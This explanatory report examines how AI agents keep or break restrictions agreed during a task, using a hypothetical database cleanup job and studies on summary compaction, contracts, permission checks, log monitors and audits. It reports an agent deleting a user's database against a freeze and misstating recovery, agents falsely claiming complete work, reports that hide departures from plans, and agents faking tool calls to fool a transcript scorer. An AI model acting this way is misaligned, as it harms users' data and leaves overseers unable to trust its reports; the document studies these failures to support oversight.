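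Users can make a restriction a little more likely to survive compaction. Labelling it as important raised its survival rate from 24.4% to 38.3% in one configuration, and restating it later in the conversation also helped. Compacting earlier seems to help more, since some summarisers kept about 90% of restrictions when the conversation was a tenth as long. A long job would then need more frequent summaries, though.

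*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven other models. None of them broke a rule that was fully visible, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of runs. In a follow-up, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in 0% when the rule was restored to the same summary. GLM-5.1 had looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. A company that tests only the model doing the work could miss this risk, because another model may write the summaries.

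Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when a rule was in the system message, the developer's opening instructions that the software preserves, but raised violations by 50 percentage points when a user had given the same rule in conversation. A fixed rule in the system message therefore has an advantage over a restriction agreed at midday, but only because of where it is stored. The software could store a negotiated restriction there too.

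Both papers propose a version of this. Chen's software adds the rule back after every compaction, which reduced violations to 0% and took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any restriction into a separate list, and attach the list to the summary. More than 90% of restrictions survived, and models chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. However, the small model reads only what the user writes, so the list would probably miss a restriction that the agent proposed and the teammate accepted with just "OK". This is another reason for the teammate to repeat the terms in full.

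### Forgetting with the agreement still in view

A restriction can lose its influence even if no summary removes it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models a list of prohibitions and obligations near the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 followed an instruction to avoid bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, when the model still included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all the rules throughout.

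An agent that keeps sending the agreed progress reports can therefore seem to remember everything, even when the ban no longer affects what it does. In Gamage's tests, compliance recovered if the rules were restated before it collapsed. It is uncertain how far this result applies to databases. A model can use bullet points in any answer out of habit, whereas deleting records takes a specific command, and Gamage did not test prohibitions of that kind.

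Recalling a restriction when asked is also easier than applying it unprompted. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models could retrieve information almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text, but were much worse at acting on it at the right moment without a question to prompt them. Psychologists call the ability to remember to act at the right moment prospective memory, and *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) also studies it in models. If a teammate asks "You remember about the backup?" and the agent answers correctly, this shows only that the agent can recall the restriction, and it may still fail to apply it.

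In *PM-Bench*, an agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it has to choose an everyday activity and decide whether any of its postponed tasks is now due, such as taking medication at nine in the evening or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts tasks done on cue, $FP$ counts actions that weren't due and $FN$ counts missed tasks. An agent that does eight tasks on cue, misses two and takes two wrong actions scores 80%. The best set-up averaged 65.1% over eight models. In it, GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%, the highest score for any model.

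The weakest results were on situations that a mid-task agreement often creates. The best set-up handled 47.2% of cases correctly when somebody had cancelled, changed or rescheduled a task, and the best figure for tasks carried over from an earlier day was 50%. When the agent had to find the cue by checking a source other than the clock on its own initiative, such as its email, no set-up got above 16.7%. The database agent is therefore unlikely to find out by itself that the backup check has been postponed, and the teammate should tell it.

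*PM-Bench* tests obligations, so its scores don't show how often an agent would break a ban. They are still relevant to bans with an end condition, where a false positive is the more dangerous mistake because the agent resumes writing before the check. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes gave the best results on changed tasks, but also raised the number of false positives across the eight models from 199 to 489. Having the agent keep a running list of pending tasks reduced the number to 134. Liu and Gabriel's results therefore suggest that a written list is better than frequent reminders for a ban.

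### The Replit deletion

The best-known breach of a restriction set during a task happened in July 2025, and its cause is still hard to establish. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to "freeze" the code and later returned to find that it had erased his database of business contacts. SFist (2025) reports that he had also given it a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. In screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked".

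Any of the three causes could explain this case. After nine days of work, the software may have dropped the freeze from the model's input. The freeze may still have been in the input while the agent kept working in its usual way. Or the agent may have accepted a freeze it had no way to apply to the database.

The agent's own explanation can't establish why it broke the agreement, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from whatever is then in the conversation. This agent also wrongly said that nobody could undo the deletion. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and the company did recover the data. To identify the cause, an investigator would need to know what text was in the model's input and what permissions it had when it issued the command.

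## Should the agreement be written in words or in code?

Keeping a restriction in a list outside the conversation stops compaction from deleting it, but an agent can read the list and still break the restriction. If the teammate turns the restriction into a program that checks each command, the agent's memory and willingness matter much less. The program applies exactly what somebody wrote into it, including any mistakes. A restriction written in words can cover situations that nobody listed, but a person or a model has to interpret it.

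### A board game with contracts

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared the two forms in a board game called CT-Bench, with language models as the only players. Two players start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom right. Seven squares are red and seven are blue, and a player gives up one chip of the matching colour to enter a square. The start and goal squares are green, and both players have green chips. One player starts with 14 red chips and no blue, and the other with 14 blue and no red. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for every chip left over, and nothing for failing to reach it.

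The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20 boards both can finish alone, on 20 each needs exactly two chips from the other, and on 40 only the blue player needs help.

In the main version of the game, one player promises to pay for some of the other's later moves, usually in return for a similar promise. No chips change hands in advance, and the player who made the promise can refuse to pay when the move comes. Paying uses up a chip worth 5 points, so a player who needs no more help does better by refusing. Without contracts, the models failed to honour 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to honour 1%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 94%.

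Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before anyone moved. In the coded version, another model turns the agreed terms into a short list of squares and who pays for each, which both players must approve. The software then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay ends the game with zero points. In the worded version, the whole negotiation serves as the contract. Whenever a player wants to move to a square, a judge model reads the negotiation and decides whether it covers that square. If it does, the chip is transferred automatically, as in the coded version. The third type of contract is also in code, but it doesn't cover payments for squares. Instead, it transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other player.

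So the software enforced the worded contracts too. The comparison shows how well the players and the judge worked with each form, but it can't show what happens when nobody enforces a worded agreement.

On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with the coded list of squares, 61% with no contract and 46% with a worded contract. The next table breaks down the results for all 80 boards by model.

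| Model | Promises not honoured, no contract | Both finished, no contract | Both finished, coded list | Both finished, worded contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% |

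Nearly all the gain from coded contracts came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without contracts. Contracts written in words hurt Haiku and Maverick most, and both had already been cooperating well. The contracts that transferred points hardly changed the overall finishing rate (62%, against 60% with no contract).

### Why the worded contracts did worse

Worded and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game. Players who depended on each other needed help with four squares between them, so most pairs still had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4 with a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a worded one. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract in its reasoning 94% of the time with a worded contract and 74% with a coded one. Wyse and colleagues conclude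 that worded contracts made the models rely too much on what they had already agreed, so they stopped trading too early.

The same thing happened in a version where players swapped chips on the spot and had no promises to break. On boards where each player needed the other, pairs without a contract earned 93% of the highest possible joint score, compared with 64% for pairs with a worded contract. A worded contract could evidently lower scores even when it had little to enforce.

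I would not put the whole difference down to wording, though.

The coded version also had an approval step that could reveal misunderstandings before play began. The models made such mistakes while negotiating. In one game, the red player offered a red chip for a blue square, where it would have been useless. Players with a worded contract never had to approve a summary of it, and might have done better if they had.

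The judge may also have kept players from finishing by turning down moves that the contract covered. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, all because it confused a square with a neighbouring one, but that figure doesn't show how often it wrongly turned moves down.

Coded contracts were most useful against an unreliable partner. When the smaller Qwen model moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points. With a coded list, Qwen couldn't break its promises, and both players did better. GPT-4.1's average rose to 48.5, and Qwen's rose from 51.5 to 65.2.

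All six models are now old, and the researchers told them to be selfish. Each model played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board, except in 320 games between different models. GPT-4.1 played every board five times, and its finishing rate varied across those runs by about 10 percentage points with contracts written in words but by 3 or less with contracts written in code. The ranking of the contract types stayed the same, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

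The database agent could make the same kind of mistake as the players who stopped trading. After agreeing not to write to production, it might assume nothing else needs care and pause the reporting job without asking. The teammate can guard against this by adding, "This only covers production writes, so ask me about anything else that could affect customers."

### Limits on resources

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term commitment device for any mechanism that can enforce a commitment. Its examples are escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which people are bound only if enough others join. Developers could connect agents to these existing devices or build new ones. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, and hardware. It also notes that an agent can commit itself by destroying some of its options. An agent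 that gives up its write permission does this in a small way. Commitment devices can make both promises and threats credible, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions automated blackmail as a possible misuse.

The simplest devices for software agents count things. Ye and Tan begin with an engineering team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of \$47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

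$$C=(I,O,S,R,T,\Phi,\Psi).$$

One form of agent contract specifies the input, the required output, the skills the agent may use, its resource budget, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. The contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. A monitor checks the budget after each action and stops an agent that has exceeded it. An agent may also split its budget among sub-agents, as long as their shares don't add up to more than its own budget.

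In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems, with and without a contract. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The average without a contract was already below the contract's limit of 50,000, so much of the reduction probably came from cutting off a few very long runs and from allowing fewer rounds of revision (three instead of six). The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. Ye and Tan note that this difference is not statistically significant, but with 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real drop. In their experiment with 50 research tasks, the budgets given to sub-agents never added up to more than the total budget.

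A token budget does very little to enforce the midday agreement, because a command that deletes a whole table takes only a few tokens. The list of permitted skills is more useful, since the teammate could leave production writes off it.

### Rules on behaviour

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) deals with what an agent does rather than how much it uses. A contract has preconditions that must hold at the start, invariants that must hold throughout, "governance" rules about which actions are allowed, and recovery steps. The invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within $k$ steps. In the database job, the ban on production writes would be hard. A rule to send a progress message after every table could be soft, because the agent can recover by sending the message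 late.

An agent satisfies the hard part of a contract if

$$\Pr\bigl[C_{\mathrm{hard}}(t)=1\ \text{for every step } t\bigr]\ge p,$$

where $C_{\mathrm{hard}}(t)$ is the fraction of hard rules it obeys at step $t$. This is a demanding condition in a long job. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a breach only 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100}\approx 0.366$. To reach 99% over the whole job, it could afford only about one breach in 10,000 steps.

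Recovery improves the figures considerably. If the agent repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance that it leaves none unrepaired is at least

$$1-100\times 0.01\times 0.05=0.95.$$

But the 95% is the chance of repairing every violation, so it applies to late progress messages. Deletions without a sound backup can't be repaired, so the relevant figure for them is still 37%, the chance of avoiding every violation.

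Bhardwaj also models drift, a score for how far an agent's behaviour has moved from what the contract requires. The agent tends to drift at a rate $\alpha$, and enforcement pulls it back at a rate $\gamma$ times the current drift. Ignoring random variation,

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\alpha-\gamma D,$$

so drift settles where the two effects balance, at $D^*=\alpha/\gamma$. Doubling the strength of enforcement halves the long-run average. This is useful for gradual problems such as an increasingly careless tone, but an agent with low average drift can still delete a table once.

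The main experiment covered seven models acting as financial advisers in 420 sessions. In half of the sessions, the model saw the contract's rules and got one chance to rewrite a reply that broke a soft rule. In the other half, it saw no rules. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged compliance. Compliance with hard rules averaged 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without, and the improvement was statistically significant for only two models. The software logged violations of hard rules but didn't block them, so the result measures the effect of showing a model the rules and correcting some of its replies, not how well software can block a forbidden action.

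Compliance with soft rules was lower with contracts (82.9%) than without them (98.2%). Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", arguing that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen. This explanation is unconvincing because he also reports running the same evaluator on the sessions without contracts, and it should have found such violations there too. The rules may have made the models' replies worse, or the evaluator may have treated the two groups of sessions differently.

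The evidence on drift is weak as well. Bhardwaj did not measure drift in sessions without contracts, so he had no baseline. In longer sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, which doesn't look like settling. In another test with five versions of the contract, each model's average drift was the same to three decimal places in every version. Bhardwaj describes these as independent runs, but independent runs of a language model would normally differ at least slightly.

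### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that stops a forbidden action before it runs, even if the agent is hostile. The parties write down clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that completes the contract, and a deadline. The agent works inside a closed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. With each tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps every clause true. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is wrong, the call doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

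In simplified form, let $B(x)$ mean that the clauses hold in situation $x$. Let $K$ be all the situations that fit what the agent can see, and let $T_a(x)$ be everything that could follow from action $a$ according to the tool's description. The agent must prove that

$$B(x')\ \text{holds for every } x\in K\ \text{and every } x'\in T_a(x).$$

A single possible outcome that breaks a clause is enough to block the call, however unlikely it is.

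In their running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can measure how good a hotel is, so the parties choose a particular model and prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's rating as true.

In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and gets a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded answer. It then books a different hotel, rated 8, for €900. It could then prove that another booking for €1,100 stays within the budget, but not one for €1,101. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock blocks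 this too, although it has no way to recognise the email as a trick.

Ciliberto and colleagues support the design with theorems, which they also formalised in the proof language Lean 4. The travel example illustrates the design but doesn't test it. The theorems hold for any agent, but only if the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools are correct. They don't guarantee that the agent will get anything done, because it can't act unless it finds a proof. The Airlock also can't correct a contract that expresses the wrong thing.

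For the database, the clause could require that either the agent has made no production writes or the backup is sound. Suppose the agent wants to run its cleanup script, which also writes to the production log table. If the script's description mentions this write, the agent can't prove the call safe, so it discovers the problem before doing any damage. An agent that doesn't know what a script does can't run it either. But if the description leaves out the log table, the proof succeeds and the write goes ahead.

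### The midday agreement as a permission

A company doesn't need a proof system for one restriction. It can use a permission that stays closed until a particular event opens it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks rules of this kind against an agent's tool calls, using temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. If $w$ stands for a production write and $b$ for the report that the backup is sound, the midday agreement is

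$$\neg w\ \mathsf{W}\ b.$$

This means no $w$ until $b$, and no $w$ at all if $b$ never happens. The operator $\mathsf{W}$ is called "weak until". The ordinary "until" also requires $b$ to happen eventually, so the agreement would count as broken if the teammate went home without checking. As a program, it might look like this:

```
backup_sound = false

when the teammate's account reports "backup sound":
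    backup_sound = true

before each database command:
    if it writes to a table on the production list
       and that table is not the log table
       and backup_sound is false:
           block it and tell the agent why
```

The event is "backup sound" because the agreement's literal wording is flawed. The agent promised to wait "until you've checked the backup". If the teammate checks it and finds it corrupted, a program that follows those words opens the permission just when it should stay closed. A colleague would understand what the teammate meant, but *NOMOS* (2026) warns that software without judgement executes a defective rule exactly as written.

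*NOMOS* compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. These checks rely only on tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. For the same reason, the teammate's account has to send the event that opens the permission. If the agent could send it, the agent could open the permission by misreading a log entry.

A model can do much of the translation when a rule refers to things that software can measure. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car that must close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. The system turns this rule into a reading to take, a threshold and an action. The term "production table" is harder to translate because somebody has to list the tables first.

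Software can refer doubtful cases to a person. *Agentao* (2026) describes a permission system that can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person. The system also keeps a broad standing permission from overriding a restriction set for a single run. This matters for the database job because the company's normal settings may well let the agent write to production.

It also matters where the check runs. A check on the agent's tool calls may receive only the command "run cleanup.sh", not the writes inside the script. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system instead, and its 190 test cases include ways of evading checks on tool calls. For a database, it is simpler to remove write permission from the agent's account, so that writes from any script using that account fail. A scheduled job that runs under a different account would still be able to write.

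### What the permission does not cover

Suppose at half past twelve the agent copies the customer table to a test server and deletes the old records from the copy. It then changes a setting so the live software uses the copy. The agent has only read from the production table, so the permission never blocks anything. But the old records have disappeared from the live service, and new orders are going into a table that nobody backs up. The original table still exists, so the company can repair most of this, but it can't undo the exposure if the test server has weaker security and someone has already seen the customers' details.

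One response is to trace where data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a policy language that can do this through a chain of events, even when the chain passes through several agents. With it, the teammate could forbid changes to anything that came from production. But the archive probably consists of records that were once in production, so this rule would also block the agent's assigned work. Someone has to specify which copies to protect, and that depends on why the teammate wanted the restriction.

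The permission also doesn't account for changes after it opens. If the teammate approves the backup at one o'clock and the agent starts deleting at four, the backup lacks three hours of new records. The permission can be too strict as well. If a faulty program starts corrupting production data and the only fix requires writing to that data, the software will block the fix until a person steps in.

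### A record with both

Code is best for limits on things the software can observe, such as a table, an amount, a recipient or a time, especially when a breach would be irreversible. The ban on production writes suits code for both reasons. "Don't do anything that would confuse customers" has to stay in words, because nobody could list every command that might confuse a customer. The purpose of a restriction also belongs in words, since the agent can use it to decide what to do in a case the code doesn't cover.

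A model can judge the worded terms, as in CT-Bench, but it should not be the only protection against permanent damage. Three wrong approvals in 1,155 is about one in 385, and a cleanup job can easily involve hundreds of commands. Using a different model for the judge than for the agent doing the work also helps. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where either did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap. A judge built on the same model as the agent could plausibly misread a restriction in the same way, though the agents in this study were not judging agreements.

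For the database job, a record with both forms could look like this:

| Part | In words | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We must be able to undo a mistaken deletion | None |
| Restriction | No production writes, except to the log table | Block writes to the listed tables |
| End | When I've checked the backup and it's sound | "Backup sound" event from the teammate's account |
| Time limit | If I haven't confirmed by five, stop for the day | Suspend the agent's access at 17:00 |
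| Unclear cases | Ask before copying customer data or changing what the live software reads | Ask a person before any export or settings change |
| Not covered | Pausing the reporting job; we haven't discussed it | Ask a person |

The last row is there because some CT-Bench players treated a partial agreement as a complete one. OpenAI's sample scope record would put most of the middle column in a free-text field, and ordinary software can enforce the right-hand column. The teammate should approve both columns, as the players approved their coded list, because if a model wrote the code, it could have mistranslated the words.

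The parties also need a rule for when the words and the code conflict. For a safety restriction, a sensible default is that the stricter version applies and the agent reports the conflict. If the code would allow a write that the words forbid, the agent waits. If the code blocks something the words allow, the agent asks the teammate to correct the code instead of looking for a way around it.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) suggests keeping limits that several contracts share in a separate document with its own version number. The company could keep its list of production tables this way, so that every agreement that refers to the list also covers any table added later. The same framework counts a justified refusal or a request for help as an acceptable outcome of a task. The database record should do the same, so that an agent that stops at five o'clock with the archive half cleared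 is not counted as having failed.

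## How can anyone check that the agreement was kept?

A permission can keep an agent from writing to the production tables, but the teammate may still want to check whether any writes got through. Somebody may have misconfigured the permission, or a scheduled job may have written under another account. No permission enforces the parts of the agreement that exist only in words. How hard an agreement is to verify depends mostly on what it restricts.

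### What a checker has to see

| Restriction | What the checker must see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No production writes until I've checked the backup | Every database command, with its time and account | The record may have gaps |
| Don't do anything that would confuse customers | What customers saw and how they reacted | Effects can appear late and have other causes |
| Don't pick records to delete just because they're quicker to delete | Why the agent picked those records | The same deletions fit several reasons |

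The ban on production writes is the easiest to check, because a write is a single event that the database can record. The teammate could also count the rows in each production table at midday and again at one o'clock, but this is less reliable because customers place orders all the time. A changed count may come entirely from their orders, and the count could stay the same even if the agent deleted rows, as long as customers added the same number.

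Checking effects is still worthwhile because it can reveal changes that don't appear in the record of writes. If an agent points the live software at a copy of the customer table, it hasn't written to production, but a customer may well complain that their old orders have vanished.

Since even an unintended breach counts, the checker needs to know what the agent was thinking only when the restriction itself mentions reasons.

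### A monitor for the midday agreement

A short program can read the database's log to check whether the agent obeyed the ban on production writes. The program starts at midday in the state "closed", meaning that the agent must not write, and switches to "open" when the teammate reports that the backup is sound.

```
state = closed

for each log entry, in order of time:
    if it is "backup sound" from the teammate's account:
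        state = open
    otherwise, if it is a write by the agent, or by a job the agent started,
       to a production table other than the log table:
        if state is closed:
            report a breach
```

Here is how it would handle an imaginary hour:

| Time | Log entry | State afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:04 | Agent deletes rows from an archive table | Closed | – |
| 12:20 | Agent adds a row to the production log table | Closed | – |
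| 12:41 | Agent deletes 300 rows from the customer table | Closed | Breach |
| 13:05 | Teammate reports that the backup is sound | Open | – |
| 13:10 | Agent deletes more rows from the customer table | Open | – |

The breach at 12:41 stays on the record even though the backup turned out to be sound. The company was lucky, and the teammate should know that before giving the agent more access.

A permission can prevent a breach, but the monitor reports one only after it has happened. Most of the ways the monitor can fail involve the log. The log should come from the database itself, because the agent's own list of tool calls may show only that the agent ran a script, not what the script did. If the database numbers the log entries in order, a gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing.

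The monitor can also miss a breach if the events it compares are timed by different clocks. If the teammate sends a report at 13:05 through a chat program whose clock is two minutes slow, the program records it at 13:03. A write at 13:04 then seems to come after the report, and the monitor misses the breach. Putting both events into one log avoids this. A monitor that has lost its connection to the log will also report no breaches, so the teammate should test it with a harmless write that ought to trigger it.

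### Tracking commitments from events

A company with many agreements would not want to write a new monitor for each one. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) presents a general method using the event calculus, a logic in which a fact holds from when one event initiates it until another terminates it. The method treats a commitment as a fact of this sort. In the paper's example of an online shop, the merchant is committed to delivering the goods if the customer pays. Payment replaces this with an unconditional commitment to deliver, and delivery terminates that commitment.

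At the end of the transaction, the checker looks for unconditional commitments that are still open. If it finds one, somebody has not done what they promised. The method restricts the parties only where they have promised something, so a merchant can send the goods before the customer has asked for a price. Similarly, the database agent could clear the archive tables in any order.

This test works for obligations but not for the midday ban. If the teammate goes home without checking the backup, the ban is still open at the end of the day, although the agent has obeyed it perfectly. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, solved this by distinguishing commitments to achieve something within a period from commitments to maintain something throughout it. They write $e(t_1,t_2)$ for the former and $u(t_1,t_2)$ for the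 latter. With a five o'clock limit on the ban and a half past twelve deadline for the list of tables, the agent's commitments are

$$C\bigl(\text{agent},\text{teammate},\,u(12{:}00,17{:}00),\ \text{no production writes}\bigr),$$

$$C\bigl(\text{agent},\text{teammate},\,e(12{:}00,12{:}30),\ \text{list of tables sent}\bigr).$$

The monitor can report a breach of the ban as soon as a write occurs, but it can report a missing list as a breach only after 12:30. The teammate's "backup sound" message would end the ban early.

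Chesani and colleagues also point out that nobody can detect a breach of a promise to achieve something if it has no deadline, because whoever made the promise always has more time. If the agent says only "I'll send you the list", a monitor would still show that promise as pending a year later. The teammate should therefore ask for a deadline whenever the agent agrees to do something.

These methods work only after somebody has turned the conversation into formal commitments and events. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a checker that works on the messages themselves. It sits between two negotiating agents, logs everything, and compares each message with the negotiation's rules before passing it on. If a message breaks a firm rule, for example by referring to a turn after the deadline, the checker returns it to the sender with an error. It flags but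 still passes on messages that are allowed but odd, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one.

One test of the checker used two Llama models that negotiated over how to divide two goods, with 30 negotiations per condition and no human participants. A fixed message format alone led the models to agree every time, so the checker could not raise the agreement rate. It also barely changed the quality of the deals. The smaller model's deals achieved 76% of the best possible joint value without the checker and 78% with it, and the larger model's achieved 84% and 83%. Results were more consistent with the checker, with the standard deviation falling from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger. The larger model's drop is small enough to be chance.

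In a companion experiment, the models bid in a sealed auction whose rules make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. But the larger model's winning bid equaled its valuation in all 30 auctions, and the smaller model's did in only one. Checking only who won would have shown no difference between the models. Albayaydh and Zhao could tell them apart because they had assigned the valuations themselves, which a company checking a real agent can't do.

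Their software also missed some agreements. They read three free-form negotiations that it had recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agent had never written "ACCEPT", and in the other it had written it on the same line as the terms instead of on a line of its own. A company whose software picks agreements out of a chat should expect similar errors. A message checker of this kind could reject a reply that accepted an outdated version of the midday agreement, but it would not detect a write to the database.

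### The agent's own report

When the job ends, the agent will normally send a summary, which may be all a busy teammate reads. Shin's theorem on text and behaviour implies that the summary alone can't show whether the agent complied, but somebody can compare it with a log. Tang and colleagues did the simplest version of this, counting a false claim when a model wrote "Reminder set" but no tool call in the same turn had set one. A statement such as "I made no production writes before the check" takes more work to verify, because the checker has to search the log for the whole period before the check.

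*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons for longer jobs. The researchers gave twelve models five sets of files to review, for example to find security flaws in a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, and nobody put obstacles in the way. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its sub-agents. Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

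A judge model then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the record of what the agent had read. The table shows how agents described their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
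| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in only 366. Even if it correctly reported a complete review in all 366, most of its claims of a complete review were false. Agents that made false claims also missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

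These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The study also tested an obligation, reading every file, so it did not test whether agents admit to breaking a ban. It shows that an agent can misreport its actions even when its own input contains an accurate record of them.

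Requiring agents to delegate to sub-agents made complete reviews more common. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent did not disclose the gap. A teammate who tells the database agent to have a sub-agent check its work should therefore also ask to see the sub-agent's log.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. On average, the final report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports have to omit most actions, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But if the reported actions were chosen at random, a single forbidden write would appear in fewer than one report in ten. A model that tried to infer the types of action the agent had taken from the report alone scored 0.20, where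 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Agents said what they had not done in only about 5% of their claims, so a teammate who wants to know whether a restriction was kept will usually have to ask. Some of the claims about results were also unsupported. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. This would be a serious problem for restrictions, because an agent that planned to avoid production and then wrote to it might report that it had avoided it. The finding is a reason to check reports against logs, but it is weak evidence that agents cover up their departures, because the way resemblance was measured accounts for part of the result. The measure compared sequences of action types.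 If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the log. Reports could therefore resemble the plan more closely only in sessions where the agent had departed from it.

The comparison fails if the agent can alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The database log should therefore be on a system where the agent has no write permission.

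### Auditing a sample

A program can check every production write, but somebody has to use judgement to decide whether an action might confuse customers. If a person can't read every action, they can read a random sample. When a fraction $p$ of actions are breaches, a sample of $n$ actions from a long log contains at least one breach with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of actions are breaches, a random sample of 100 actions contains at least one breach with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. A sample of about 300 raises this probability to 0.95.

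Random sampling can show whether an agent is habitually careless, but it is a poor way to find a single breach, such as one disastrous deletion. If the agent took 1,000 actions and one was a breach, a random sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including it, and the teammate would have to read 950 actions for a 95% chance.

A company could instead have a language model judge every action. Suppose 5 of 1,000 actions are breaches, and the judge catches 90% of breaches but also flags 2% of innocent actions. On average it flags 4.5 breaches and $0.02\times 995=19.9$ innocent actions, so the share of flags that are correct is

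$$\frac{4.5}{4.5+19.9}\approx 18\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how common breaches are and how often the judge raises false alarms:

| Breaches in 1,000 actions | False alarm rate | Average number of flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 64 | 70% |
| 5 | 2% | 24 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 2% | 21 | 4% |

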